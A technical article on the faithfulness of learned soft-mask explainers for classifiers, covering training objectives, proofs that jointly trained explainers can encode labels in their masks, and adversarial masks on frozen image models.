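# Faithfulness of learned soft-mask explanations: whether the inputs a trained explainer keeps are the ones the model uses

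## What a learned soft mask is and what it claims

A learned soft mask is one way to explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Suppose a hospital has a trained classifier for chest X-rays and wants to know which parts of one image led to the answer "enlarged heart". It can train another neural network, the explainer, which takes the same image and returns a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Pixels with weights near 1 are supposed to be the reasons for the answer, and those with weights near 0 are supposed to be irrelevant. The same method works for the words of a review or the columns of a table. Pixels, words and columns are all called features. Some authors call the explainer a selector or a masker. The mask it returns is soft because each weight can take any value between 0 and 1. A hard mask has only zeros and ones, so it either keeps a feature or removes it.

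People train explainers mostly because the alternatives are slow. LIME, a popular older method, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on many altered copies of one input. Kernel SHAP, another, estimates what each feature contributes on average across many subsets of features. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Explain* that both methods need thousands of model evaluations per input, while a trained explainer needs one forward pass. On a batch of 10,000 inputs, their explainer took much less time than either method, even including training. For images, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) report in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* that their method produces more than a hundred masks a second on a standard graphics card, whereas optimising a separate mask for each picture normally takes over 100 iterations per mask. They also argue that a mask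 optimised for one picture overfits that picture, and that a network trained on many pictures is less able to do so.

### The masked input

Write f for the model to be explained, x for its input and m(x) for the explainer's mask. Nothing in the explainer's design guarantees that its weights have anything to do with f. The link comes from building a masked input and checking what a model makes of it:

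z = m(x) ⊙ x + (1 − m(x)) ⊙ b

The sign ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication, and b is the value that replaces what the mask removes, such as zero, a blurred copy of the image, an average or a random draw. A weight of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, a weight of 0 replaces it completely, and a weight in between blends the feature with b.

Suppose a classifier has three features and computes f(x) = σ(2x₁ + x₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It ignores x₃. For the input (1.5, −1, 3), the sum is 2 and the probability of the class is 0.88. Suppose the explainer returns the weights (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). With zero as the replacement value, the masked input z is (1.35, −0.2, 0.3) and the probability rises to 0.92, because the mask has shrunk the one feature that counted against the class. With 1 as the replacement value for every feature, the same mask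 gives z = (1.45, 0.6, 1.2), which changes the sign of the second feature and raises the probability to 0.97.

The mask is written m(x) because the explainer computes its weights from the input x. A weight can depend only on the value of its own feature, which is how Chen and colleagues describe soft attention, a weighting scheme built into many networks. It can also depend on the whole input, as it does in their explainer and nearly all later ones. This makes sense because a single pixel's value is hardly enough to determine whether the pixel belongs to a dog or a carpet.

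But the second design has a side effect. Say the explainer gives x₁ a weight of 0.9 when x₃ is positive and 0.1 when x₃ is negative, and always gives x₃ itself a weight of 0. With zero as the replacement value, an x₁ of 1.5 then turns into 1.35 or 0.15, and anyone who reads z₁ learns something about x₃, which the mask has officially thrown away. For a linear model with coefficients wᵢ and zero replacement, the effect of a small change in feature j on the masked sum is

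wⱼ mⱼ(x) + Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ · ∂mᵢ(x)/∂xⱼ

The first term is the path of influence that the explanation shows. The second runs through the weights on all the features, and it can be large even where mⱼ(x) is zero. If each weight depended only on its own feature, the sum would reduce to the single term i = j, and one feature could not act through another's weight. The dependence of weights on other features makes encoding possible, where the pattern of selection is more informative about the label than the selected values are.

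### What the training rewards

The usual training loss for an image explainer has three parts:

loss = −log f_c(z) + λ₁ · (average of m) + λ₂ · (roughness of m)

f_c(z) is the probability that the model gives to class c when it reads the masked input, so the first part is small when the model keeps its prediction. The second part grows with the amount of input kept. Without it, the explainer could return a mask of all ones. The third part adds up the differences between neighbouring weights, which favours connected regions over scattered specks and makes it harder for the mask to form faint patterns that fool the classifier. Explainers for tables and text usually drop the third part. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts relative to the others.

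Extra loss terms are common. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) adds three. The first pushes each mask weight m towards 0 or 1 by summing m − m², which is zero only at those two values. The second keeps the classifier's internal activations close to those on the original image. The third requires the prediction to hold when random content fills the masked area.

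With λ₁ = 0.1, zero as the replacement value and no roughness term, the basic loss on the made-up classifier is 0.227 when the mask keeps everything: 0.127 from the prediction and 0.1 from the mask. The mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) lowers the loss to 0.119, and the best possible mask, (1, 0, 0), lowers it to 0.082. A perfectly trained explainer would therefore leave out x₂ because it lowered the class's score for this input, even though f adds x₂ into every sum it computes.

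The first part of the loss can be changed to require that the masked input reproduce the model's full output, not just favour the winning class. Suhail and colleagues include such a term. In the example, the mask (⅔, 0, 0) then reproduces the probability of 0.88 exactly. The weight is ⅔ because dimming x₁ by a third happens to make up for the missing x₂, so it doesn't mean that x₁ is "two-thirds important".

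The size of the highlighted region also depends partly on how heavily the experimenter penalizes the mask's area and roughness. In Suhail and colleagues' examples with a frozen image classifier, heavy penalties leave only a small patch of a dog highlighted, while lighter penalties let the mask spread over the whole animal.

### Three ways to train an explainer

The loss above has f itself read the masked input. That is the oldest arrangement of the three: the model stays frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change, and only the explainer learns. With φ for the explainer's parameters, the objective is

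minimise over φ: average of [ −log f_c(z) + penalties on m ]

Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate explainer in this way for each of three ImageNet classifiers, on 250,000 images. The explainer receives both the image and the class to be explained, but at first it learned to ignore the class and highlight whatever object dominated the scene. They fixed this by supplying a wrong class 30% of the time and penalizing any mask in those cases. Their loss also has a fourth term, the probability of class c when the mask is inverted to remove the highlighted region and keep the rest.

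*Learning to Explain* (Barkan, Asher and colleagues, 2023) presents LTX, which applies the same approach to modern vision models. The explainer starts as a copy of the explained model's backbone, and the replacement value is a single number learned during training. The paper lists four loss terms (prediction, mask size, inverted mask, smoothness), but LTX uses only the first two. After general training on as few as one image per class, LTX tunes the explainer on each new image for up to 25 steps and keeps the version that does best on a chosen test. This per-image tuning makes it slower.

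Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019), in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, say that freezing f ensures that the mask accurately reflects which inputs the trained network needs. That seems too strong. Freezing does ensure that the explainer has to satisfy f rather than a stand-in, but the mask (1, 0, 0) also satisfied a frozen f. A further objection, from Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, is that masked inputs are out of distribution for f, meaning unlike anything in its training data, so its outputs on them may mean little.

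Joint training avoids that particular trouble. A new network, the predictor, reads the masked inputs, and it learns alongside the explainer. With q for the predictor, θ for its parameters and R(m) for a charge on the amount selected, the pair solves

maximise over φ and θ: average of [ log q(y | z) − λ R(m) ]

L2X, the method of Chen and colleagues, is the best-known case. In theory, it picks the features with the most mutual information with the model's answer, roughly those that most reduce uncertainty about it. Its training objective is a lower bound on that quantity. The user fixes the number of features, k, in advance, so L2X needs no penalty for size. Because choosing k features outright has no gradient, L2X draws k random weight vectors, each close to a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It then multiplies each feature by the largest weight that feature gets in any of the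 k vectors. After training, it drops the randomness and reports the k features with the highest scores. The explained model supplies the target probabilities during training but is never run on a masked input.

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of features vary from one input to the next. Its selector gives each feature a probability of being kept and samples from those probabilities, and the objective penalizes each feature kept. A third network predicts from the full input and is used only to stabilize training. INVASE handles the missing gradient with a technique from reinforcement learning, which makes it slow to train, according to *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026). *Hide&Seek* also trains jointly, but it applies the soft formula directly, with b drawn at random from each feature's values in the data. Its lay summary compares the weights to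 a dimmer dial. The penalty on mask size starts at zero and grows with the square of training time, so the predictor can learn before features start to disappear.

REAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, separates the two jobs. The predictor trains on inputs from which a fair coin has removed each feature or not, with no regard to the explainer:

maximise over θ: average of [ log q(y | x with random features removed) ]

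The explainer then has to choose features that satisfy this predictor:

maximise over φ: average of [ log q(y | z) − λ · (number of features kept) ]

The predictor and explainer can be trained in the same loop, or the predictor can be trained first, as long as the explainer's choices never influence the predictor's training. The predictor is trained on inputs with features removed at random, so it is used to masked inputs and has not learned to read information the explainer might encode in its choice of features. The drawback, as Ellinson and colleagues note, is that the predictor must predict well from any subset of the features. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ such subsets.

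### Faithful or plausible

A mask that neatly covers the dog in an image can be convincing even if the model relied on something else. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms for this distinction. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually arrived at its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful one as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the reasons, and assumes those were the model's reasons.

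Two of their rules apply directly to masks. The first is that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test faithfulness. It measures plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The second is that the test should not use human-provided labels, because the explanation of a wrong prediction has to be as faithful as that of a right one. Some familiar evidence fails this standard. Dabkowski and Gal count how often a box around the mask matches the box that people drew around the object, and report an error of 36.7% for their best explainer, close to the 34.3% of a system trained on such boxes. This is impressive localisation, but it would be evidence of faithfulness only if we already knew that the classifier relied on the whole object and nothing else, and the mask was meant to help us find out roughly that.

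Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is pointless to ask whether or not a method is faithful, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and so a counterexample can always be found. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. This seems right for soft masks, though it makes the claim "these features drive the prediction" harder to define precisely.

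### What "drive" can mean

A set of features is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when one replaces everything else, and necessary if the prediction changes when one replaces only that set. A set can be sufficient without being necessary when the input holds more evidence than the model needs. For example, if a classifier answers "seal" whenever it finds at least one seal, then either animal in a picture of two seals is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the classifier would still find the other.

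Dabkowski and Gal illustrate the difference between sufficiency and necessity with a photograph of seals. The smallest region that alone gave a confident classification held part of a single face with whiskers, and the classifier was over 90% sure. The smallest region whose removal prevented a confident classification was much larger. They wanted masks that do well on both criteria, so they included an inverted-mask term in their loss. LTX, as Barkan and colleagues ran it, has no such term and trains only for sufficiency. The method of Suhail and colleagues also trains only for sufficiency, and its mask for a photograph of an otter keeps about 2% of the pixels and preserves the label with high confidence. We can conclude that 2% was enough, but not that the classifier ignored the other 98% when it had the whole photograph. Among tests of explanations, insertion tests are closer to measuring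 sufficiency and deletion tests are closer to measuring necessity.

"Drive" can also blur the difference between a claim about the model and a claim about the data. Jethani and colleagues define the goal of feature selection as finding a small set S for which the distribution of y given the features in S equals the distribution of y given all of x. They note that this distribution may be either the one that generated the data or a trained model, so the same formula can express two different questions. Dabkowski and Gal describe a dataset in which polar bears are the only animals photographed with snow, so a classifier could recognise them perfectly by detecting snow. Because the bear and the snow predict the label equally well in this dataset, an explainer that highlights the bear is right about the data but wrong about that classifier.

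Joint training can cause this confusion even when the targets come from the explained model, as in L2X, because the new predictor can reproduce the classifier's answers on this dataset from the bear as well as from the snow. REAL-X has the same weakness because its predictor is also a separate network, and in its usual form that predictor learns from the labels in the data. Training against a frozen model keeps the explanation closer to the model, unless the explainer's target is the correct answer. Phillips and colleagues trained an explainer to keep a frozen network's predictions of chemical solubility accurate, and the test error was 0.831 with the mask and 0.846 without it. The explainer had presumably learned something about solubility that the network had missed. If so, its mask partly reflects the chemistry rather than what the network uses.

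## Proofs that a mask can carry the answer itself

When an explainer and a predictor are trained together, they can use the mask as a code for the answer. Jethani and colleagues proved that, under a few assumptions, the pair of networks with the best possible score on the usual training objective does this.

### One kept feature can name the class

Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 1 is about hard masks. A special token replaces every removed feature and is never a feature's real value, so the predictor can always detect which features are missing. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that the number of classes K is at most the number of features D, and that the penalty rises with every additional feature kept. They prove that the best jointly trained explainer and predictor keep at most one feature of any input.

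The proof works by counting masks. To get every label right, the predictor needs at least K distinguishable inputs, one per class. The number of different masks that keep at most n features is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n)

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. For n = 1 the sum is 1 + D, which is more than K, so every class can have a mask of its own. The explainer works out the class from the full input and keeps only the feature assigned to that class. The predictor then looks up the class from the position of that feature. The predictions are perfect, and keeping a second feature would raise the penalty without improving them.

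For handwritten digits, D is 784 and K is 10. Keeping the top-left pixel could stand for 0, keeping the next pixel for 1, and so on along the top row. Those pixels are black in nearly every image, so their values reveal almost nothing about the digit. If a mask has to keep 40 pixels to make a digit recognisable, and each kept pixel adds 0.01 to the penalty, its penalty is 0.40, while the code gets the same accuracy with a penalty of 0.01. In Jethani and colleagues' experiments, L2X learned a code of this kind when it could keep only one pixel.

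With two classes, the mask can encode the answer even more simply. An explainer for the chest X-rays could remove the whole image for "normal" and keep one arbitrary patch for "enlarged heart".

Lemma 1 assumes that the input fully determines the label. This always holds when the label is the class predicted by a trained model, because an ordinary classifier gives the same answer to the same input every time. It can fail for labels recorded in data, since two patients with the same measurements can have different outcomes. The lemma therefore fits explaining a model better than explaining data. Its limit on the number of classes is also easy to meet. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, and the ImageNet classifiers have 1,000 classes.

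Jethani and colleagues extend the counting argument to uncertain labels in their Lemma 3, where each mask stands for a set of class probabilities instead of a single class. With two classes and 784 pixels, 785 masks keep at most one pixel, enough to express the probability of a class in steps of about 0.13 percentage points. Allowing a second pixel raises the number of masks to 307,721. Unlike Lemma 1, Lemma 3 shows only that such a pair of networks exists, not that it scores better on the objective. Still, a pair that predicts almost perfectly from one or two pixels would be hard for a faithful explainer to outscore.

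### Features that decide which other features matter

An explainer can drop a switch feature even if the other features it keeps are sensible. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital that predicts mortality among patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient's troponin is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to how severe the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. The troponin result matters for every patient because it determines which image to look at.

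A jointly trained explainer can keep only the heart image for patients with one troponin result and only the chest X-ray for patients with the other. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so leaving the result out doesn't reduce its accuracy. A doctor who reads the explanation sees only the image, not the blood test that made it relevant.

Lemma 2 states this for any label whose distribution follows a decision tree. The switch features sit at the branching points, and each leaf of the tree has its own set of features from which the label's distribution follows. The sets may overlap, but no two leaves may have the same set. Write S(x) for the features in the leaf that input x reaches, and T(x) for those features plus the switch features on the way there. Then compare the training objective for an explainer that keeps T(x) with the objective for one that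 keeps only S(x):

keep T(x): average of [ log F(y | x) − λ R(|T(x)|) ]

keep S(x): average of [ log F(y | x) − λ R(|S(x)|) ]

F(y | x) is the true distribution of the label, and R(|S|) is the penalty for keeping |S| features. The prediction terms are equal because the kept set identifies the leaf, and the predictor can learn a separate rule for each leaf. The penalty is smaller for S(x), so the objective favors leaving out the switch features. In one of Jethani and colleagues' examples, the sign of feature 11 determines whether features 1 to 8 or features 4 to 10 generate the label. The two sets share five features but still differ, so the kept set reveals the sign.

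Jethani and colleagues argue that L2X omits switch features, even though it has no size penalty, if k is the smallest number of features that allows the best prediction. A larger k leaves room for the switch feature, but the objective doesn't specifically reward including it.

Lemma 2 has a small gap. Its proof compares only two explainers, and the counting argument suggests that a code that keeps even fewer features will often exist. That code might keep a single arbitrary feature, possibly even the switch feature. The proof does establish that the correct selection, T(x), is never optimal under these assumptions.

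### What fractional weights add

Each weight in a hard mask conveys only whether a feature was kept. A soft mask lets the explainer pass much more information to the predictor. The following argument is derived from the formula for the masked input and does not come from Jethani and colleagues.

If zero is the replacement value, position j of the masked input holds

z_j = m_j(x) · x_j

Because the weight can depend on the whole input, the explainer can set position j to any number between 0 and x_j. If x_j is 2.0, a weight of 0.35 puts 0.7 there. That 0.7 could be the class probability, which the explainer has computed from all the other features. A predictor that copies position j to its output would then be as accurate as the classifier hidden inside the explainer. If the replacement value is b_j instead of 0, the position can hold any number between b_j and x_j, so the explainer can't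 pass information this way only when x_j equals b_j.

This removes the need for K ≤ D, because one position can distinguish as many classes as numerical precision allows. For instance, the values 0.1, 0.2, and so on through 1.0 could encode the ten digits. A user who sees the weight 0.35 would probably conclude that feature j was moderately important, when 0.35 is only the factor that turns 2.0 into 0.7, one of these codes.

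Penalizing the average weight does little to stop the explainer from encoding the answer in the mask. The explainer can reduce a weight from 0.35 to 0.0035, which shrinks the masked input from 0.7 to 0.007, and the predictor can learn to multiply by 100 to recover the same message. The penalty on that weight is then a hundred times smaller. Adding a term like the m − m² of Suhail and colleagues does not help much either, because it also falls, from 0.2275 to about 0.0035.

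The same trick works without any code. The explainer can give every feature a weight of 0.01, and the predictor can scale the features back up. The mask is then almost empty and accuracy is as high as with the full input, but the weights don't show which features matter. Limits on numerical precision or on the size of the predictor's parameters would eventually interfere. Random replacement values would also interfere, because each position would then hold 1% feature and 99% noise.

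Some explainers use gates that are nearly binary, which narrows the channel. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, introduced one called HardKuma for selecting words in a text. For each word, the explainer outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which set the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution, a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. The gate draws a number k from it, stretches the result, and clips it:

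t = l + (r − l) · k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

With l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, the stretched number t can fall anywhere between −0.1 and 1.1. Clipping turns everything below 0 into exactly 0 and everything above 1 into exactly 1. The method then multiplies the vector that represents the word by h. The probabilities of the two exact values are

P(h = 0) = F(−l / (r − l))

P(h = 1) = 1 − F((1 − l) / (r − l))

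where F(k) = 1 − (1 − k^α)^β. For α = β = 0.5, a case that Bastings and colleagues use as an illustration, this gives a 15.7% chance of exactly 0 and a 20.6% chance of exactly 1. The remaining 63.7% of draws are still fractional. A trained explainer can choose shapes that put far less probability in the middle, but the gate does not force it to.

Fractional weights can also remain after training. At test time, the method checks whether 0, 1 or a fractional value is most likely for each word. If it is a fractional value, the method uses the mean of the Kumaraswamy distribution, which is about 0.53 for α = β = 0.5.

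The larger improvement may be in the penalty. Bastings and colleagues penalize the expected number of words with nonzero weights. A word with a tiny weight therefore adds as much to the penalty as a word with a weight of 1, so shrinking the message no longer reduces the penalty. But they train the explainer and the predictor jointly, and each gate depends on the whole text, so the choice of words can still encode the answer. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) describes a similar gate, Hard Concrete, which applies the same stretching and clipping to a different starting distribution.

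### Dropping a feature because of its own value

Ellinson and colleagues prove a result about switch features that needs weaker assumptions than Lemma 2. In their example, a café's profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales when it is 20°C or above. The temperature matters every day, but only through the range it falls in, so the difference between 23°C and 27°C has no effect of its own.

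A correct explainer always keeps the temperature. Suppose instead that the explainer replaces the temperature with 0 on every warm day, and the predictor treats a 0 in that position as meaning "20°C or above". Nothing changes on cold days. On warm days the prediction stays the same but the explainer keeps one feature fewer, so the average loss falls by λ times the share of warm days.

The same construction works for whichever range is most common, which gives their Corollary A.2. If a feature affects the label only through its range, some explainer and predictor can omit it at least as often as its most common range occurs. They remain as accurate as the correct pair and have a lower loss. For example, if 60% of days are warm, the temperature can be missing from 60% of the explanations. Omission rates measured on synthetic data often come close to this bound.

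The predictor could confuse a removed temperature with a real reading of exactly 0°C, but Ellinson and colleagues point out that this hardly matters for a continuous feature, because the probability of any one exact value is zero. Replacing the temperature with its average instead of 0 would indicate the removal just as clearly.

The corollary covers numerical predictions as well as classes, and it doesn't require the branches to use different features. In a second example, an ice cream seller makes sales only when the temperature reaches 25°C. No other feature matters, so both leaves have the same empty set of features and Lemma 2 does not apply. The explanation can still omit the temperature on every hot day.

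The ice cream example also shows that the problem does not depend on an explainer that reads the whole input. The weight on the temperature can be

m₁(x₁) = 0 if x₁ ≥ 25, and 1 otherwise

which is a function of the temperature alone. No feature acts through another's weight here, but the temperature acts through its own. The masked input holds the real temperature on cool days and 0 on hot days, so the predictor always knows which kind of day it is.

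Checking how the output responds to small changes in temperature would not reveal this. On a 30°C day, the weight is 0, and it stays 0 if the temperature rises or falls by a degree, so both terms of the sensitivity formula for masked linear models are zero. The information passes through the jump at 25°C, which does not affect the derivative at 30°C.

### A definition of encoding

These examples have something in common, which Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned into a general definition. They treat an explanation as two pieces of information: which features the explainer selected, and the values of those features. Write S for a set of features, x_S for their values, and E_S for an indicator that is 1 if the explainer selects exactly S and 0 otherwise. An explanation method encodes if, for some explanations that occur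 with positive probability,

y is not independent of E_S given x_S

In words, someone who already knows the values of the selected features can still learn something about the label from the fact that the explainer selected them. Puli and colleagues show that this amounts to two conditions. The values x_S must leave some doubt about whether the explainer would select S, and the answer must change the probabilities of the label:

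P(E_S = 1 | x_S) ≠ 1

P(y | x_S, E_S = 1) ≠ P(y | x_S, E_S = 0)

The main example has three bits, a, b and c, each the result of a fair coin flip. The label y equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. The explainer selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never selects c.

Suppose that a is 1. Half the time c is also 1, and the label is then 1 with probability 0.9. The other half of the time c is 0, so the label follows b and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who knows only the value of a therefore gets

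P(y = 1 | a = 1) = ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.7

Now suppose they also learn that the explainer selected a. That means c must be 1, and the probability rises:

P(y = 1 | a = 1, explainer selected a) = 0.9

If the explainer had selected b, the probability given a = 1 would have been 0.5. The difference between 0.7 and 0.9 comes entirely from c, which never appears in the explanation. The label is 1 half the time whatever the value of c, so c helps predict it only in combination with a or b. A search for features that individually predict the label would therefore miss c too.

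An explainer that selected a and c when c is 1, and b and c when c is 0, would not encode the answer in its selection. For example, the values a = 1 and c = 1 give a probability of 0.9. These values also determine which features the explainer selects, so knowing the selection adds no information.

A noiseless version of the example shows how encoding can confuse a user. Suppose the label equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and that a = 0 and b = 1. If c is 1, the explanation is "a = 0" and the label is 0. If c changes to 0, the explanation becomes "b = 1" and the label becomes 1. Only c changed, but neither explanation includes it, so the user can't tell from them why the label changed.

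Puli and colleagues describe explanations that do not encode as having a "what you see is what you get" property. An explanation can have this desirable property without being good. For example, a method that always selects a patient's hair colour does not encode, because the selection never varies. A selection can also depend on hidden features without encoding, as long as those features add no information about the label. In one of their examples, a noise variable unrelated to the label decides which of two features to show, so the choice adds no information about the label.

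Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding works for data and for models, but it is written for hard selections. Applying it to a soft mask requires a cutoff, such as 0.5, above which a weight counts as a selection. The earlier explainer that gives every feature a weight of 0.01 would then select nothing for any input. A constant selection doesn't encode, so this explainer would pass, even though its predictor used the full input. The accuracy reported with an explanation should therefore be measured with the hard mask that the user sees, not the soft mask used in training.

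### Position, prediction and marginal encoding

Researchers had informally described several cases of encoding before it was defined. Puli and colleagues sort these cases into three types and show that the definition covers all three.

In position encoding, the location of the selected feature reveals the answer, and the feature's value is irrelevant. One example is a method for distinguishing bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. It selects the patient's height if the full record makes pneumonia likely and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can diagnose the patient as accurately as a model with the full record. The proof of Lemma 1 also uses position encoding.

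In prediction encoding, the explainer first works out the answer from the whole input and then selects a feature associated with that answer. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews that also describe the writer's day. In one kind of review, the day was "terrible" and the film was either "good" or "not great". In the other kind, the day was "not great" and the film was either "not great" or "terrible". Across reviews, "terrible" is a stronger sign of a negative opinion than "not great". So if a review calls the day terrible and the film not great, the explainer can read the film's description, conclude that the review is negative, and select "terrible", even though the word describes the day. Had the film been "good", the explainer would have selected something else, so the selection of "terrible" reveals more than the word's presence in the text does.

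In marginal encoding, the explainer uses a switch feature to decide which other features to select, then leaves the switch feature out. The three-bit example and the troponin case are both instances. Puli and colleagues also describe images in which a coloured patch determines whether the label comes from the animal at the top right or the one at the bottom right. An explainer that shows only the relevant animal has used the patch's colour to choose that animal but left the patch out of the explanation.

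Position encoding is probably the least dangerous type for users, because an explanation that highlights hair colour or an empty corner of an image looks absurd. Prediction and marginal encoding select features that are real evidence, or at least look like it, so users are less likely to notice what the explanation omits. A doctor who sees a heart scan highlighted, for example, has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

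### Where training and frozen models differ from the proofs

All of these results are about the best possible networks, which real training may not find. INVASE sometimes does select switch features, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to incomplete optimisation. Ellinson and colleagues stress that their corollary proves only that a leaking pair exists. Training might reach a different solution, or find a code that drops the feature even more often than the corollary guarantees.

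Some codes may be hard to learn because the explainer and the predictor have to change together. Dropping the temperature on warm days hurts accuracy until the predictor learns to treat a missing temperature as a sign of warmth, and only then does it help. This joint change may be difficult once both networks have converged on a solution that doesn't use the code, and easier early in training, before either has converged.

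If poor optimisation protects the explanations, better optimisation could make them worse. Jethani and colleagues raise a version of this concern about using a separate evaluator to choose among jointly trained explainers. They note that this procedure would depend on training falling short of its optimum, since an explainer at the optimum would encode the answer in its mask. A larger network or a longer training run normally improves results, but under joint training it may just make the encoding more efficient.

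The proofs also depend mostly on a predictor that can learn the code. A frozen model was not trained to link a lone pixel in the top row with the digit 3, so the position code from Lemma 1 would normally fail with it. The same goes for REAL-X's predictor.

But encoding can occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues prove that if an explainer may select only one feature in the three-bit example, selecting a or b according to c is optimal even when the predictor's output correctly reflects what each value implies. They also construct a model with an attention mechanism, which weights parts of the input when it computes its answer. The largest attention weight falls on one of two features, depending on a third, so using the attention weights as an explanation would never reveal the third feature, even though no explainer was trained.

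With a frozen model, an explanation can also omit a switch feature for a simpler reason. Suppose f is an accurate, frozen model of the café's profit, zero is the replacement value, and the explainer's loss rewards preserving f's prediction while removing as much of the input as possible. On a warm day, replacing the temperature with 0 makes f use the cold-day formula, which generally changes the prediction, so the explainer has to keep the temperature. On a 12°C day, the replacement doesn't change the prediction, because f uses the cold-day formula at both 12°C and 0°C. The best explainer therefore drops the temperature on every cold day, without needing to encode anything in the mask.

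## Experiments on frozen classifiers: masks that create evidence

A frozen image classifier can't learn a code, but small, carefully patterned changes to a picture can flip its answer even when a person would barely notice them. A mask edits the picture, so training an explainer to keep or destroy a prediction can produce such changes. The resulting mask, called an adversarial mask, marks the pixels that made the edit work, which may not be the pixels the classifier relied on in the original picture.

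### How a faint pattern adds up

Subtracting the original input from the masked input gives the change that the mask makes to feature j:

z_j − x_j = (m_j − 1)(x_j − b_j)

The mask can only move a feature towards its replacement value, but it can move each feature by a different amount. Training finds useful amounts by following the gradient, which for a frozen model is

∂f_c(z)/∂m_j = ∂f_c(z)/∂z_j · (x_j − b_j)

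The first factor is the classifier's sensitivity to pixel j, and the second is how far and in which direction the mask can change that pixel's value. Neither factor depends on whether the pixel shows part of the object. If darkening a patch of sky lowers the score for "cup" slightly, an objective that rewards a lower score will darken the patch.

Each change can be tiny because there are so many pixels. Suppose every pixel in a 224 by 224 greyscale photograph is 0.5 away from its replacement value, and a small change to any pixel changes the class's logit (the score that the classifier converts into a probability) by 0.02 times as much. For roughly half the pixels, moving towards the replacement value lowers the logit. A mask that gives those pixels, about 25,000 of them, a weight of 0.98 and all the others a weight of 1 moves each of them by 0.01 and lowers the logit by about 5 in total.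 The probability of the class falls from 0.99 to about 0.40, but the mask has removed only 1% of the image on average, so a penalty on the amount removed would barely increase.

Masks meant to preserve a prediction have the same problem in reverse. Most of their weights are near 0, so the classifier sees mostly replacement values, and small weights can create a faint pattern on that background.

The formula also shows why the replacement value matters. With black or grey, x_j − b_j is large over most of the image, so the mask can create almost any pattern. With a blurred copy of the image, x_j − b_j is only the fine detail the blur removed, which is close to zero in a clear sky. But because blurring changes smooth areas so little, it does little to hide the evidence in a picture of a seashore or mountains, where most of the information is in broad, smooth areas, as Dabkowski and Gal point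 out.

### From GoogLeNet to vision transformers

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, first demonstrated that a mask can create evidence. They optimised a separate mask for each picture to find the smallest deletion that would make the image classifier GoogLeNet lose confidence in its answer. In a photograph of a cup, the mask drew highly structured swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole, the obvious target. GoogLeNet no longer classified either picture correctly. The paper lists a smoothness penalty at its usual weight for the second picture, so the penalty alone didn't prevent the marks.

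Dabkowski and Gal published a starker case in the same year. Their classifier identified a tabby cat in a photograph with high confidence, but no longer did so after they multiplied the photograph by an adversarial mask whose effect is almost invisible to a person. The mask hid no part of the cat, so it gave no information about which parts of the photograph the classifier had used.

Both demonstrations consist of pictures, without measurements, and their masks were optimised on single images. Dabkowski and Gal expected a trained explainer to overfit less, but conceded that it could in theory learn adversarial masks. Phang, Park and Geras (2020) considered this a practical risk in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, and some of their results are at least consistent with that.

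They trained explainers against a fixed ResNet-50, another image classifier, with a two-part objective. The classifier had to recognise the object in the masked image, and its probability for that class had to fall when the mask was inverted. The resulting masks had an average weight of only 11.6%, and their overlap with boxes that people had drawn around the objects scored 23.6 out of 100. Phang and colleagues then changed the second part, so that the inverted mask had to leave the classifier as unsure as possible across all classes. The average weight rose to 35.5% and the overlap to 53.7. One explanation is that a small adversarial edit can push down one class fairly easily, but can't so easily produce even doubt among a thousand. The overlap score is weak evidence for this, though. It measures plausibility, and simply keeping the whole image would have scored 59.8. (Training against a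 changing pool of classifiers raised the overlap further, but Phang and colleagues say the masks then no longer explain one particular classifier.)

Newer papers still address this problem. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, write that optimising an input without constraints inevitably takes it outside the range of inputs the network handles predictably. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, optimise masks for frozen vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Much of their method, SEAMS, consists of safeguards. At every step it fills the removed area with newly distorted copies of the image and a heavily blurred copy. It then crops, rotates and recolours the result before passing it to the transformer, partly to prevent masks that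 rely on artifacts of the blur.

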